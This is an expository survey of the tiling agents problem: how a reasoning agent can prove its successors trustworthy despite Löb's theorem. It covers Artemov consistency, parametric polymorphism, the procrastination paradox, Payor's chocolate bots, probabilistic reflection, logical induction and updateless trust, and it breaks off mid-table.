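We construct s(x) by taking the derivation that x codes, choosing a partial truth definition that covers all its formulas, and proving that every line is true. The last line therefore cannot be 0 = 0′. *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* (Grobner, 2026) extends the result to many other theories, including the set theory ZF.

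Artemov's *Non-Compact Proofs* (2025) explains why this does not conflict with Gödel's theorem. No single finite fragment of PA is enough for all the proofs s(x), because more complex derivations need more complex truth definitions. If one fragment were enough, PA could prove it sound and derive the usual consistency sentence. Artemov concludes that logic does not prevent AI systems from verifying themselves.

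Heck (2019), in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*, objects that the statement PA proves here is extremely weak. A much weaker theory proves the corresponding statement about *every* theory that contains Robinson arithmetic, even PA with 0 = 0′ as an extra axiom. It can do so because any such theory either verifies that x codes no contradiction or is inconsistent and proves everything, which are the same two cases as in Weaver's puzzle of reflectively coherent trust. Artemov replied that Heck had misunderstood the proposal, and Heck answered that Artemov's argument was just an informal proof of the same weak statement.

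In the 2026 paper, Artemov accepts that one can build a selector from these two cases alone, and excludes it by also requiring an informal proof that explains why no derivation ends in a contradiction. He adds that the usual approach needs informal judgment too, because some artificial formulas that seem to express consistency are easy to prove. This is a reasonable defence of the list as a definition of consistency, but it does not help the reservoir program, whose checker works only with formal statements and cannot use what PA proves about the two selectors to tell them apart.

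Gadsby does not take sides on whether the list is the right definition, but proves a result that shows how much selector proofs can establish. If a computation can decide whether any given number has a property F, then PA has a selector proof of F exactly when PA proves

if PA is consistent, then F(x) for every x.

When F(x) is "x does not code a proof of 0 = 0′", this becomes "if PA is consistent, then PA is consistent".

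In the register example, the parent can use a similar selector for any file its successor might present, to prove that the file does not contain a valid proof of 3 × 5 = 12. This certifies one action at a time, which the parent could also do by checking the file directly. To let the successor act on its own, the parent needs the conclusion for all files at once. It would have to infer "for every x, F(x)" from "for every x, PA proves F(x)". Weaver showed that no consistent theory of the usual kind always allows this inference.

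The engineers could instead build this step into the parent as a rule for action. If PA is sound, the rule is safe for properties that a computation can decide, and the parent could use it to approve a successor that reasons in PA. But by Gadsby's result, the parent would then in effect be using PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, and so would any successor with the same rule. Artemov reports that Kurahashi and Sinclaire independently noticed that PA has no selector proof of this stronger theory's consistency. The parent could therefore approve only successors that lack the rule.

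## Can an agent approve an endless line of equals?

A parent that reasons in T+ω can start a line of a billion agents, but the line has to end because every approval uses up a level of trust. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to construct a line that never ends, in which each agent approves the next and none reasons in a theory weaker than PA.

### Trusting the next theory on a condition

Suppose we have an infinite list of theories T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, each consisting of PA and the soundness schema for the *next* theory on the list. No theory endorses itself. Each theory is defined in terms of the next, so the definition has no starting point, but Stiennon, in *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*, reports a proof that exactly one sequence of theories fits a definition of this kind.

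Every theory on this list is inconsistent. PA can prove that each of them proves the next one consistent, and *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) recounts a theorem of Harvey Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay that rules this out for consistent theories. Let S be PA plus the claim that some theory on the list is consistent. Each Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, so it proves the claim and everything else that S proves. If some Tₙ is consistent, then S is consistent too. This argument can be formalized in S, so S proves its own consistency and, by Gödel's second theorem, is inconsistent. PA therefore refutes the claim, so no theory on the list is consistent.

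Yudkowsky and Herreshoff avoid this by attaching a condition to the trust. For every formula A(x), Tₙ has the axiom

if n does not code a proof of 0 = 0′ in ZFC, then for every number x, □Tₙ₊₁(⌜A(x)⌝) → A(x).

If ZFC is consistent, the condition holds for every n, and for each n it can be proved in Tₙ by calculation. Suppose the parent reasons in Tₙ and its successor in Tₙ₊₁. The parent reads in the successor's code that the successor takes an action only if Tₙ₊₁ proves that the action achieves the goal G. The parent confirms the condition, applies the axiom and concludes that every action the successor takes achieves G. The successor can approve an agent that reasons in Tₙ₊₂ in the same way, and so on forever.

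Löb's theorem does not apply, because Tₙ₊₁ proves less than Tₙ. Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, which Tₙ₊₁ itself does not prove. The agents get weaker, but never weaker than PA. The theorem of Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay doesn't apply either, because PA cannot prove that every theory in the sequence proves the next one consistent. To do so, PA would have to prove that the condition holds for every n, which means proving that ZFC is consistent.

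The theories are consistent as long as ZFC is. Suppose first that ZFC is inconsistent, and let N be the smallest number that codes a contradiction in it. The condition fails for N, so T_N adds nothing to PA. Then T_N₋₁ is PA+1, the theory before it is PA+2, and T₀ is PA+N. ZFC proves that all these theories are consistent, so it proves that if ZFC is inconsistent, T₀ is consistent. Now suppose that T₀ is inconsistent. ZFC can verify this by calculation and so prove its own consistency, which it cannot do if it is consistent. So T₀ is consistent if ZFC is. The other theories are then consistent by induction, because if Tₙ₊₁ were inconsistent, Tₙ would prove both that Tₙ₊₁ is inconsistent and that it is consistent. Łełyk and Walsh credit the logician Albert Visser with a similar sequence.

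### Trust for κ more steps

In the second construction, parametric polymorphism, all the agents use exactly the same theory. Fallenstein tried an early version on a toy game in *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1*, but the first proof there contained a mistake.

We add to PA a constant κ, which stands for some number, but no axiom says which. The theory Tκ also has, for every sentence A(κ), the axiom

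if κ > 0, then □Tκ(⌜A(κ)⌝) → A(κ − 1).

If the theory proves something about κ, the axiom lets an agent conclude the same thing about κ − 1. As before, a more general form covers all of a successor's possible actions at once.

Suppose the reservoir program may take an action only if Tκ proves that the dam will then hold today and for the next κ days. Without such a proof, it locks the gates and switches itself off, which we assume is permanently safe. On day 1 an engineer offers it a replacement that follows the same rule in the same theory. The program has to prove that the dam will hold from day 1 to day 1 + κ. It can check day 1 directly, which is enough if κ is 0. If κ is greater than 0, the program reasons that tomorrow the replacement will act only on a proof that the dam holds from day 2 to day 2 + κ. The axiom lets the program conclude this with κ − 1 in place of κ, so the dam holds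 from day 2 to day 1 + κ. This covers the remaining days, so the program can approve the replacement. On day 2 the replacement can approve its own replacement by the same proof, with each date one day later.

For a sentence A that does not mention κ, the axiom is "if κ > 0, then □Tκ(⌜A⌝) → A". If Tκ proved that κ > 0, this would give the soundness schema, and Tκ would be inconsistent by Löb's theorem. But Tκ does not prove that κ > 0, because all its axioms are true when κ is 0. They are also true when κ is any other number. If every theorem of Tκ is true when κ is 5, the axioms are true when κ is 6, since they require only that the theorems hold for 5. The theorems are then true when κ is 6, and the same reasoning applies to 7, 8 and so on.

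The program has proved only that the dam holds through day 1 + κ. Since its theorem is true for every value of κ, the engineers can conclude that the dam will hold on every day.

### The button that nobody presses

Some goals have no deadline. Suppose a different agent is on duty each day, and one of them has to press a button eventually, but it doesn't matter when. Each agent presses the button unless, by the end of its day, it has found a proof that some later agent will press the button if it waits.

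In the conditional sequence, the agent on day n can prove in Tₙ that if it waits, someone will still press the button. The next day's agent will either press it or find a proof in Tₙ₊₁ that a later agent will, and the agent on day n trusts Tₙ₊₁. The proof is valid, so the agent waits if it has time to find it. Every later agent has the same proof in its own theory and also waits, so nobody ever presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox.

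Each agent has proved that someone will press the button, which is false. The theories in the conditional sequence are therefore consistent but unsound. Their basic mistake is that each proves ZFC inconsistent, while we are assuming that ZFC is consistent. To see why they prove this, suppose we add to each Tₙ the axiom that ZFC is consistent. Each enlarged theory proves that the next one is consistent, because if Tₙ₊₁ refuted the new axiom, the axiom would be false. PA plus the axiom can prove that this happens for every n, since the condition now always holds. By the argument of Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay, the enlarged theories are all inconsistent, so every Tₙ refutes the new axiom.

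This explains how the line can seem to go down forever. One can prove in T₀ that some number N codes a contradiction in ZFC, and hence that the trust ends at N, as in an ordinary countdown from PA+N. One can also prove, case by case, that N is not 0, 1, 2 and so on. The theories are ω-inconsistent, like Weaver's theory with the unspecified numbers κ₁, κ₂ and κ₃. An agent that acts on them might entrust the button to a machine that presses it if it finds a contradiction in ZFC.

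If all the agents reason in ZFC, today's agent cannot infer that someone will press the button from the fact that tomorrow's agent has a proof of it, so it finds no reason to wait and presses the button itself. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as the way ZFC solves the procrastination paradox, and warn that a good solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

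The agent in this example is lucky that its default is to press. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself when it can prove that rewriting is better, stays as it is by default. Fallenstein and Soares point out that the machine cannot even prove that an action is strictly better than this default. It cannot rule out that its theory is inconsistent, in which case the unchanged machine might go on to approve any policy, including the best one.

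Parametric polymorphism passes the test. Tomorrow's agent will press the button or have a proof in Tκ that a later agent will, but today's agent can use that proof only if κ > 0. Today's agent cannot prove that κ > 0, so it presses the button itself. For the same reason, it cannot leave the choice of day to a successor, even when there is a good reason to wait.

A variant by the pseudonymous Squark (2014), discussed in *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, removes this caution. An agent may act on a proof that assumes κ > n for any n it chooses, so it never runs out of trust. When a commenter guessed that such agents would procrastinate, Squark agreed but did not think the problem severe. It disappears if we allow only goals whose failure always shows after finitely many steps. This allows "The dam holds every day", because any breach happens on a particular day, but rules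 out "Someone presses the button some day", because even after a thousand days without a press, the next agent might still press it.

The agents in this variant still believe that κ is a finite number, so they believe the line will effectively end. Squark's transfinite version was meant to correct this belief by letting κ be an ordinal. An agent that had verified κ ≥ ω would know that the line is endless, and one that had verified κ ≥ ω + 1 would also know that its successor will know this. But the approval proof replaces κ with κ − 1, and no ordinal comes immediately before ω. Squark later added a notice that the formalism is erroneous for this reason. The commenter mentions a separate extension to ordinals by Fallenstein that can express goals such as pressing the button eventually, where the agent can wait some time before choosing a deadline. This is like starting from T+ω, where the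 parent doesn't have to choose a number until it builds its successor.

### What an endless line can safely trust

The conditional sequence can also be repaired by trusting less. Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, describes joint work with Paul Christiano in which Tₙ is PA plus one axiom:

if n does not code a proof of 0 = 0′ in ZFC, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.

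Nearly the same argument as before shows that these theories are consistent if ZFC is. The added axioms are therefore true, and the theories are sound.

If the goal is that something never happens, an agent can approve its successor by proving that the successor's theory is consistent. Suppose that Tₙ₊₁ proved that the dam never fails, but the dam failed on day 500. If a computation can determine what happens on any given day, Tₙ₊₁ could also prove that the dam fails on day 500, so it would be inconsistent. Since Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, Tₙ can prove that if Tₙ₊₁ proves the dam never fails, the dam never fails. Every agent in the line can therefore approve its successor. This argument doesn't work if the goal is to press the button some day, because no single day without a press refutes the claim that the button will be pressed. The agents still can't all wait, because then the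 first agent would have proved a falsehood in a sound theory.

Each theory on this list still proves more than the next, but Fallenstein shows that the losses eventually become too small to change the theory's "proof-theoretic ordinal", a standard measure of its strength. Along the list this ordinal can only stay the same or decrease, and ordinals cannot decrease forever, so from some point on all the agents' theories have the same ordinal.

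Fallenstein and Soares extend the method to an agent that compares utilities. Suppose each day has a utility between 0 and 1, and the days are weighted ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. After ten days, all the remaining days together count for 1/1024. If an action is worse than the default, this becomes certain on some day, because even a utility of 1 on every later day would not raise the action's total to what the default has already accumulated. "The action is at least as good as the default" is therefore a claim that such a day never comes, and an agent can trust its successor about it. Discounting also removes the incentive to postpone pressing the button, provided that each day after the press adds some utility, because every day of waiting then lowers the total.

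The approval proof also works in less idealized settings. Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, allows for the installation of the successor to fail, for example because of a cosmic ray. But the parent in that proof still has to establish the full soundness schema for the successor's theory, and the parents in a sound endless sequence cannot all do this.

Łełyk and Walsh cite a computable sequence of theories in which each proves that the next one's "some day" theorems are true, and those theorems really are true. The procrastination paradox does not defeat this sequence, even though each agent's theory proves that a later agent will press the button. Since that theorem is true, some agent does press it, and an agent presses only if it has not found its proof by the end of the day. So the proofs exist, but however much time we allot to each day in advance, some agent will run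 out of time to find its proof.

An earlier theorem of Fedor Pakhomov and Walsh shows that no program can list an endless sequence of theories that are all correct about claims of the form "from some day on, the gates stay shut for good" and each prove that the next one is. The logicians Montalbán and Shavrukov independently asked whether a sequence too complicated for any program to list could have this property. Łełyk and Walsh take up a general version of their question and find that the answer depends on how the theories describe one another. If each theory refers to the next as a list of axioms, a sequence only slightly more complicated than the computable ones can work. If it refers to the code number of a program that generates the axioms, the sequence has to be more complicated than that. Engineers have to write down the line's design as a program, so the earlier theorem is the one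 that limits how far their agents can trust their successors.

### The chocolate problem

*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* poses a smaller puzzle that doesn't use numbered theories. We ask a program either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts another program, whose source code we show it, as its successor. It should say yes to the chocolate, and so should every program it accepts, every program that those programs accept, and so on. In *Working through a small tiling result*, Payor (2025) looks for a program that meets this demand and accepts itself. The programs can consult a perfect oracle about what a theory T proves, so time limits don't matter.

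The obvious definition of a good bot is

good(X): X takes the chocolate, and every Y that X accepts is good.

To avoid defining "good" by itself, Payor spells this out as a condition on chains: in every finite chain of bots that starts with X and in which each accepts the next, all the bots take the chocolate. The first bot takes the chocolate and accepts Y exactly when T proves good(Y). If T is sound, this bot is good. But to accept itself, it needs a proof in T that it is good, and so a proof that

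for every Y, □T(⌜good(Y)⌝) → good(Y).

Let Y be a bot that refuses chocolate. T proves that Y is not good, so this instance amounts to "T does not prove that Y is good", and so to "T is consistent". If T is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, so the bot rejects a perfect copy of itself.

Payor then changes the definition:

good′(X): X takes the chocolate, and for every Y that X accepts, □T(⌜good′(Y)⌝).

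A good′ bot accepts only bots that are *provably* good′. The new bot takes the chocolate and accepts Y exactly when T proves good′(Y). To accept itself, it needs a proof that

for every Y, □T(⌜good′(Y)⌝) → □T(⌜good′(Y)⌝),

which is trivial. The bot accepts itself.

This definition mentions itself only inside the provability predicate, so the diagonal lemma supplies a suitable formula. A commenter worried that many different formulas might fit, so that two bots with different versions of good′ would reject each other, but then saw that Löb's theorem rules this out. Let E be the claim that two versions agree about every bot. If T proves E, then T proves that a bot is good′ in one version exactly when T proves that the bot is good′ in the other. The two definitions then make the same demand, so E is true. This reasoning can be formalized in T, so T proves □T(⌜E⌝) → E, and by Löb's theorem T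 proves E. According to Payor, the new bot also accepts the first bot and every successor that the first bot would have accepted.

The new bot has proved less about its descendants than it seems. Suppose bot X follows the new rule, X accepts Y, and Y accepts Z. The table shows what T can prove about them from X's rule alone, before X has seen any code.

| Generation | What T proves |
|---|---|
| X | X takes the chocolate. |
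| Y | T proves that Y takes the chocolate. |
| Z | T proves that T proves that Z takes the chocolate. |

The second line holds because X accepts only provably good′ bots, and good′ bots take the chocolate. For the third line, T proves that Y is good′, and therefore that T proves that any bot Y accepts is good′. Each generation adds another "T proves", and removing it requires an instance of the soundness schema that T does not have. Engineers who are convinced that T is sound can remove every "T proves" and conclude that every bot in the sequence takes the chocolate.

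The argument depends on that conviction. Let T be PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent, and let Y be a bot that takes the chocolate and accepts any successor. T proves that PA proves every statement, and therefore that T itself does too. In particular, T proves that T proves every bot is good′. Hence T proves that Y is good′, and X accepts Y. Y then accepts a bot that refuses chocolate. The first bot, which would not accept its own copy, would at least have rejected Y, because T proves that Y is not good in the original sense.

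Payor also gives an example of a bot that the new rule wrongly rejects. It takes the chocolate and accepts Y when T proves that T *proves* good′(Y). If T is sound, then whatever it proves to be provable really is provable, so this bot accepts exactly the same successors as the new bot. But to approve it, T would have to prove

for every Y, □T(⌜□T(⌜good′(Y)⌝)⌝) → □T(⌜good′(Y)⌝).

When Y refuses chocolate, this amounts to "if T proves that T is inconsistent, then T is inconsistent". A sound T cannot prove this, for the same reason that PA cannot prove that inferring A from □A is safe. So a harmless difference in how a successor looks for proofs is enough to make the agent reject it.

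Payor calls the solution brittle and thinks a better theory of self-trust should produce such adjustments by itself. The proposed explanation for its success is that the first bot needs a single proof that all later proofs, whatever their length, are trustworthy, while the new bot needs only a proof that each later successor will come with its own proof. With this change, the reservoir program would approve a replacement because its actions will be *provably* safe, and would leave the engineers to infer that those actions will be safe. Weaver's box rule requires the same kind of trust.

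### Choosing before reading the question

*A cheating approach to the tiling agents problem* keeps the original goal but changes the order of the agent's steps. Its toy problem runs for a fixed number of rounds. In each round, the agent must say what some program returns and name its successor for the next round. The agent has too little time to run the program, but more than enough to prove in PA what it returns. The final reward is the number of correct answers.

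The agent, A, reasons in PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. Without using the question, it first searches for programs B for which it can prove what the total reward would be if every copy of A handed its work to B. It picks the B with the highest total it finds, then passes the question to B. A suitable B looks for a proof in PA, gives the answer it has proved, and names A as the successor.

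A can prove that B will get every question right because, as in the register example, a proof of a wrong answer would make PA inconsistent, which A's extra axiom rules out. A can therefore approve a line of copies of itself, even though their shared theory cannot prove its own consistency.

Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because A never has to trust what its copies will do with the extra axiom. The copies choose B before reading the question, so they all run the same search and get the same result. A needs to trust only B's later reasoning, which uses PA alone. A also doesn't work out the answers in advance, so it seems to respect the Vingean principle.

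The post's author still called this cheating, because A has found a roundabout way to copy itself. A could just as well delete the code that chooses B and appoint a version of B that names itself as successor in every round. The author could not say which principle the solution breaks, and wondered whether people also break it when they decide to solve decision theory in the abstract and then act on the result.

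In a reply, a commenter suggests giving A the full soundness schema for PA instead of the consistency axiom, and letting A modify itself as long as its successors use the schema only in ways that A can predict and simulate. The commenter admits that this might seriously limit self-improvement, since each successor needs the schema to choose its own successor. A reservoir program of this kind could approve a replacement that answers new sensor readings in ways the program had not foreseen, but not one whose better suggester might find a better B, unless the program had already found that B itself.

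## Does reasoning with probabilities avoid the obstacle?

An agent that acts only on proofs needs the step "if my successor proves A, then A". An agent that acts on probabilities could use a weaker step, such as "if my successor is 95% confident of A, then A is about 95% likely". As Demski and colleagues recount, Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, so the theorem does not rule out this weaker step.

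### Löb's theorem and degrees of belief

Let P(⌜A⌝) be the probability the agent assigns to A, and let "the agent believes A" mean P(⌜A⌝) ≥ 0.9. The counterpart of Löb's theorem would be that if the agent can prove "if P(⌜A⌝) ≥ 0.9, then A", it can prove A.

The equation 0 = 0′ is a counterexample to the probabilistic counterpart of Löb's theorem. Suppose the agent can prove that it gives "0 = 0′ is false" a probability above 0.9, and that its probabilities for a sentence and its negation add up to 1. It can then prove that P(⌜0 = 0′⌝) is below 0.1. It can therefore also prove "if P(⌜0 = 0′⌝) ≥ 0.9, then 0 = 0′", because the first half is false. If the counterpart of Löb's theorem held, the agent could then prove 0 = 0′ itself. A proof-based agent cannot argue this way, because it cannot prove its own consistency.

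Löb's argument fails at line 6, which uses KK introspection. The sentence L now means "if P(⌜L⌝) ≥ 0.9, then A". If the agent knows its own probabilities only approximately, it has to assign L a probability slightly above 0.9, say 0.901, before it is certain that P(⌜L⌝) ≥ 0.9. The argument then proves only "if P(⌜L⌝) ≥ 0.901, then A", which is weaker than L, so L does not follow.

This helps with the register task, where a successor should write only numbers it is nearly certain of. If the parent knows that its successor gives very low probabilities to equations it can refute, the parent can prove that the successor will not write 3 and 5.

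But the parent has learned only that its successor will not believe something already refuted. The successor could still be wrong about the gates, because an agent can satisfy both conditions while being 99% confident of falsehoods about the dam. The failure of Löb's theorem removes an argument against self-trust but gives no reason for it. Demski and colleagues note that Armstrong did not go on to prove a tiling result.

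### Knowing one's own probabilities almost exactly

In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász worked out how much an agent can know about its own probabilities. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced their result that a language can contain its own probability function even though it cannot contain its own truth predicate.

The probabilities have to be coherent, which means that they behave like a weighted vote among all the ways the world could be. Contradictions get 0, theorems of T get 1, and P(A) is the sum of P(A ∧ B) and P(A ∧ ¬B). The reflection principle, as *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* sets it out, is that for every sentence A and all rational numbers a and b,

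if a < P(A) < b, then P(⌜a < P(⌜A⌝) < b⌝) = 1.

Whenever the agent's probability for A lies strictly between two rational numbers, the agent is certain that it lies between them. The principle stays consistent because it uses open intervals, which exclude their endpoints.

Let D be a sentence equivalent to P(⌜D⌝) < ½, or "my probability for this sentence is below one half". Suppose the agent gives D a probability of 0.4. By the reflection principle, it is certain that this probability lies between 0.3 and 0.45. It is therefore certain that D is true, and should give D a probability of 1. If it instead gives D a probability of 0.6, it is certain that this probability is above one half, so it should give D a probability of 0. The same reasoning rules out every value except ½.

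If the agent knew this value exactly, it would be certain that P(D) is not below ½ and therefore that D is false, which would make P(D) equal to 0. Exact self-knowledge is therefore impossible. The agent can still be certain that P(D) lies within any open interval around ½, such as between 0.49 and 0.51 or between 0.4999 and 0.5001. But every such interval includes numbers on both sides of ½, so the agent never becomes certain whether P(D) is below ½. It gives a probability of ½ to P(D) being just below ½, which agrees with the probability it gives to D.

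*How to Express Selfreferential Probability* instead states the principle with a truth predicate, much as Gorbow does for factivity. In this version, if it is *true* that the agent gives A a particular probability, the agent is certain that it does.

### Existence without a program

Christiano and his co-authors prove that a suitable P exists without constructing one. For any coherent assignment of probabilities, we can list the statements that place each of its values between rational bounds. Some coherent assignments give probability 1 to every statement on that list. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then implies that at least one assignment gives probability 1 to every statement on its own list.

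No program can compute such an assignment, even roughly. A program that could estimate every P(A) to within 0.1 would output a value close to 1 for every theorem of T and close to 0 for every sentence that T refutes. But no program can separate these two groups if T is consistent and has enough arithmetic. So neither the reservoir program nor its successor can run on P.

The agent also cannot be certain of the reflection principle as a general statement, because giving it a probability of 1 leads to a contradiction, according to the *Walkthrough*. The principle is thus true of the agent, but the agent does not fully believe it, just as factivity is true but not known in the solutions that gave up known factivity. This is awkward for a parent, because it needs general facts about how its successor's probabilities behave.

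The procrastination paradox can also return. Coherence requires probabilities to add up correctly over finitely many alternatives, but not over infinitely many, so an agent can be certain that someone will press the button some day while giving each particular day a probability of 0. Leitgeb (2008), in *On the Probabilistic Convention T*, had already relied on this weaker requirement to prove the consistency of a theory that gives a sentence and the claim that it is true the same probability. Fallenstein discussed the button problem in a short report, *Procrastination in probabilistic logic*, which MIRI's *New paper* (2014) mentions.

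### Beliefs as market prices

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent that a computer could in principle run. Its probabilities are incoherent at first, but it improves them day by day.

The agent runs a market in sentences. A share in A pays $1 if A is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents means that the agent currently gives A a probability of 70%. Each day a theorem prover adds a few proved sentences to a list. A trader can follow any fixed strategy for buying and selling based on the prices, as long as a computer can run it reasonably fast. The agent is a *logical inductor* if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. Garrabrant and colleagues construct one by simulating the traders and setting each day's prices so that the traders as a group can gain almost nothing.

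This requirement forces the agent to learn. Suppose a quick program generates one theorem a day, each with a proof that will take years to find. If the agent kept pricing these theorems at 60 cents, a trader could buy one each day, wait for the proofs and become arbitrarily rich, so the prices must approach $1 long before the proofs arrive. If no quick method predicts the distant digits of π, the price of "the n-th digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

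The market can also price self-referential sentences. Let Dₙ be equivalent to "on day n, the price of this sentence is below 50 cents". At 40 cents, Dₙ would be true and traders would buy it, and at 60 cents, it would be false and they would sell. The price approaches 50 cents and gets so close that no trader can tell which side it is on. The rules help by requiring a trader's orders to vary continuously with the price, which prevents an abrupt switch from buying to selling at exactly 50 cents.

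A logical inductor can even learn to trust a theory it does not reason in. For any computable function f, the probability it assigns on day n to "PA has no contradiction with a proof of at most f(n) symbols" approaches 1 as n grows. If ZFC is consistent, the same holds for ZFC, even when the theorem prover uses only PA. However, its probability for the unrestricted statement "PA is consistent" converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1. The inductor learns that searches for a contradiction fail, but PA never rules out non-standard numbers that might code one.

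### Trusting one's later beliefs

The probability a logical inductor assigns to A today is close to the probability it expects to assign later. Bas van Fraassen's Reflection is a similar principle for people. Briggs, in *Distorted Reflection*, describes it as intuitively plausible but open to many apparent counterexamples. For instance, someone who expects to get drunk tonight and then feel sure of driving home safely should not feel sure of it now.

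Agreement on average is also too weak to count as trust. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an agent that is 50% confident of A and expects to find out the truth but then react insanely, giving A a probability of 0 if it is true and 1 if it is false. The agent's expected later probability is 50%, the same as its current one, even though it expects to be completely wrong.

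The self-trust theorem excludes this. Let Aₙ be the sentence under consideration on day n, and let f(n) be some later day. Let Cₙ be 1 if the agent's probability for Aₙ on that later day is clearly above p, and 0 if it is not above p. In a narrow band just above p, Cₙ rises steadily from 0 to 1. Then

Eₙ(1(Aₙ) · Cₙ) ≳ p · Eₙ(Cₙ),

where Eₙ is the agent's expectation on day n, 1(Aₙ) is 1 if Aₙ is true and 0 otherwise, and ≳ means that any shortfall shrinks to zero as n grows. Roughly, if the agent learned today that it would later be more than 95% confident of Aₙ, it would now become at least 95% confident too. Suppose the reservoir program sees a 20% chance that it will later be this confident that opening the gates is safe. It should then give at least 19%, which is 0.95 × 20%, to being that confident *and* right.

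The theorem would be false with a sharp threshold instead of the narrow band. If Aₙ means "my later probability for this sentence will be below one half", then an agent that learns its later probability is exactly one half also learns that Aₙ is false. The agent should generally trust its later self's probabilities, but not when it knows their exact values and the sentence is about those probabilities.

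A successor that runs the same market on the same theorems has the same prices, so the theorem also applies to its beliefs. Unlike the proof-based agents, each successor can use a theory as strong as its parent's.

### What "in the limit" leaves unprotected

The theorem gives the engineers no guarantee for any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues show that a logical inductor remains one even if we replace its prices on finitely many days with arbitrary ones. A program could therefore have absurd beliefs, including about its own trustworthiness, for its first million days and still satisfy every theorem about the limit. The known bounds on how quickly the good properties appear are poor.

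Traders' profits are also a bad measure of how much harm a mistake does. If the program badly overprices "opening the gates is safe" on one day, a trader who bets against it makes a limited profit, and the criterion rules out only unlimited profits. That one mistake could kill the people below the dam. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted proofs because small risks add up over many generations, and a limit theorem doesn't bound the risk in the next generation.

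The algorithm is also far too slow to use, and it doesn't choose actions. To approve a successor that acts for itself, an agent has to expect the successor's choices, and not just its beliefs, to be good.

### Why tiling for logical inductors is hard

A pseudonymous researcher, Diffractor, explored this step in about 2018, in work listed in LessWrong's *Tiling Agents*. The work includes a limited positive result about an agent that compares choosing its own next actions with letting some other rule choose them. Under certain assumptions, the agent eventually expects to do at least as well by choosing for itself, for any fixed number of steps.

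The proof works only if the agent can quickly write out the other rule's actions in advance. It therefore doesn't cover a rule that depends on the agent's own future prices, or any successor as capable as the agent, which are the interesting cases under the Vingean principle.

Extending the trust over longer periods is also difficult. Each further step relies on another approximate equality between expectations, and each equality is accurate only from some day onwards. If the agent plans one step further ahead every day, there may never be a day when all the equalities it needs are accurate. Diffractor compares this to swimming to an island that keeps receding.

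A third problem is that the agent learns the value of an action by taking it. It gets no feedback about a rewrite it never tries, so its estimate of that rewrite's value may stay wrong indefinitely.

### Trust as not wanting to interfere

*Understanding Trust* (Demski and colleagues, March 2025) starts from a different definition of trust. One agent trusts another if it does not prefer to modify the other when given the opportunity. The two may be separate agents or the same agent at different moments, and trust is always relative to a list of available modifications. A design tiles if an agent with that design trusts its later selves at each earlier moment.

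Ordinary agents can fail this test even when they reason perfectly. Suppose a reliable predictor flips a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it gives the agent $100 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Before the flip, a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45. After seeing heads, an agent that updates on the evidence finds that it would only lose $10 by paying, so it refuses. Before the flip, such an agent would therefore want to change its later self so that it pays.

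*Updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, removes this conflict. The agent asks which response it would have wanted to commit to before it saw anything. Let π(o) be the action it takes after observation o, and let EU(π(o) = a) be the expected utility of responding to o with a, according to the agent's original probabilities. The rule is

π(o) = the action a for which EU(π(o) = a) is highest.

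In the example, this agent pays.

A later version of the theory has the agent choose all its responses together, as one complete policy. Demski and colleagues give an easy proof that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that its rewards depend only on its outward behaviour. They find the result unsatisfying because an agent that has chosen every response in advance has no later choices to trust. They therefore return to the original rule, which chooses one response at a time.

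That rule also has a weakness. Suppose an agent chooses between a green and a red button, loses its memory of the choice, is told that this is the second round, and chooses again. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that its other self picks red, then red is worth 0.8 × $5 = $4 and green only 0.2 × $10 = $2, so it picks red. Yet if it could rewire its other self to pick green, it would. Any tiling theorem for this rule has to exclude such cases.

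### Five assumptions and two days at the reservoir

The paper's main theorem, Theorem 3, is that an agent following the original rule never strictly prefers a self-modifying action if five assumptions hold.

| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Fine-grained fairness | Rewiring a response is worth the same as only pretending to rewire it, if the agent was going to respond that way anyway. |
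| Limited self-modification | Each modification changes the response to exactly one other observation, and the new response is not itself a modification. |
| Faith in joint argmax | The agent values "the other response will be its part of the best pair of actions" at least as highly as it values the best pair itself. |
| Action coordination | The agent is certain that the other response which looks best on its own also belongs to the best pair. |
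| Knowledge of decision procedure | The agent is certain that each of its responses follows the rule, though it need not know which action that will be. |

"Argmax" means the option that gives the highest value. In an example with two observations, o is Monday's reading at the reservoir and ō is Tuesday's. On Monday the program can release some water or wait, and on Tuesday it can open the gates or keep them shut. The expected utilities of the four pairs of actions are as follows.

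| | Tuesday: open | Tuesday: shut |
|---|---|---|
| Monday: release | 10 | 6 |
| Monday: wait | 7 | 2 |

On Monday the program either releases water or waits, and at the same time it can rewire its response to Tuesday's reading. Let m be the action of waiting and rewiring Tuesday's response to "shut". The proof compares m with the best action that leaves Tuesday's response unchanged. In the table, b\* stands for the description "Tuesday's part of the best pair", and b† for the description "whatever looks best for Tuesday on its own". The program uses these descriptions without working out which action each one refers to.

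| Expected utility | Value | Compared with the line above |
|---|---|---|
| EU(π(o) = m) | 2 | |
| EU(π(o) = wait, π(ō) = shut) | 2 | Equal, by fine-grained fairness |
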